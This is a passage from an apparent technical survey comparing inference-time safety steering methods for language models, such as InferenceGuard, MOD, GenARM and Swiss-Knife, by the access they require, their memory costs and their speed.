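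| Value-filtered decoding | Hidden state | A small classifier | No second language model |
| InferenceGuard | Hidden state, sampled text | A critic, a reward model and a cost model | No |

The need for a shared vocabulary limits which models can steer each other. Wang and colleagues could use TinyLlama to steer Llama-2 and Vicuna, but had to switch to Llama-3.2-1B for Llama-3.1. Sharing a vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that two models will work well together. They suspect that SSD did worse on Vicuna because Vicuna and TinyLlama differ in conversational style.

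MOD and GenARM need another model for each goal, so the number of models matters most when there are many goals. Shi and colleagues suggest reducing MOD's memory use by storing each tuned model as a small adapter on a shared base, or spreading the models over several machines.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, or a company that serves its own closed model, can meet all of these requirements given enough memory. A customer who receives only finished text cannot use any of the methods in the table and would have to rely on something like *Safety Context Injection*, which adds a written warning to the prompt.

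A company can have the access these methods need without using them in a product. Researchers at Microsoft and Huawei worked on SafeInfer and InferenceGuard, which is evidence of interest but not of deployment. Karmakar and colleagues go a little further and recommend Swiss-Knife for uses where goals change faster than a developer can fine-tune and speed per token is not the main constraint. At 2.13 tokens a second, it is too slow for most live conversation.
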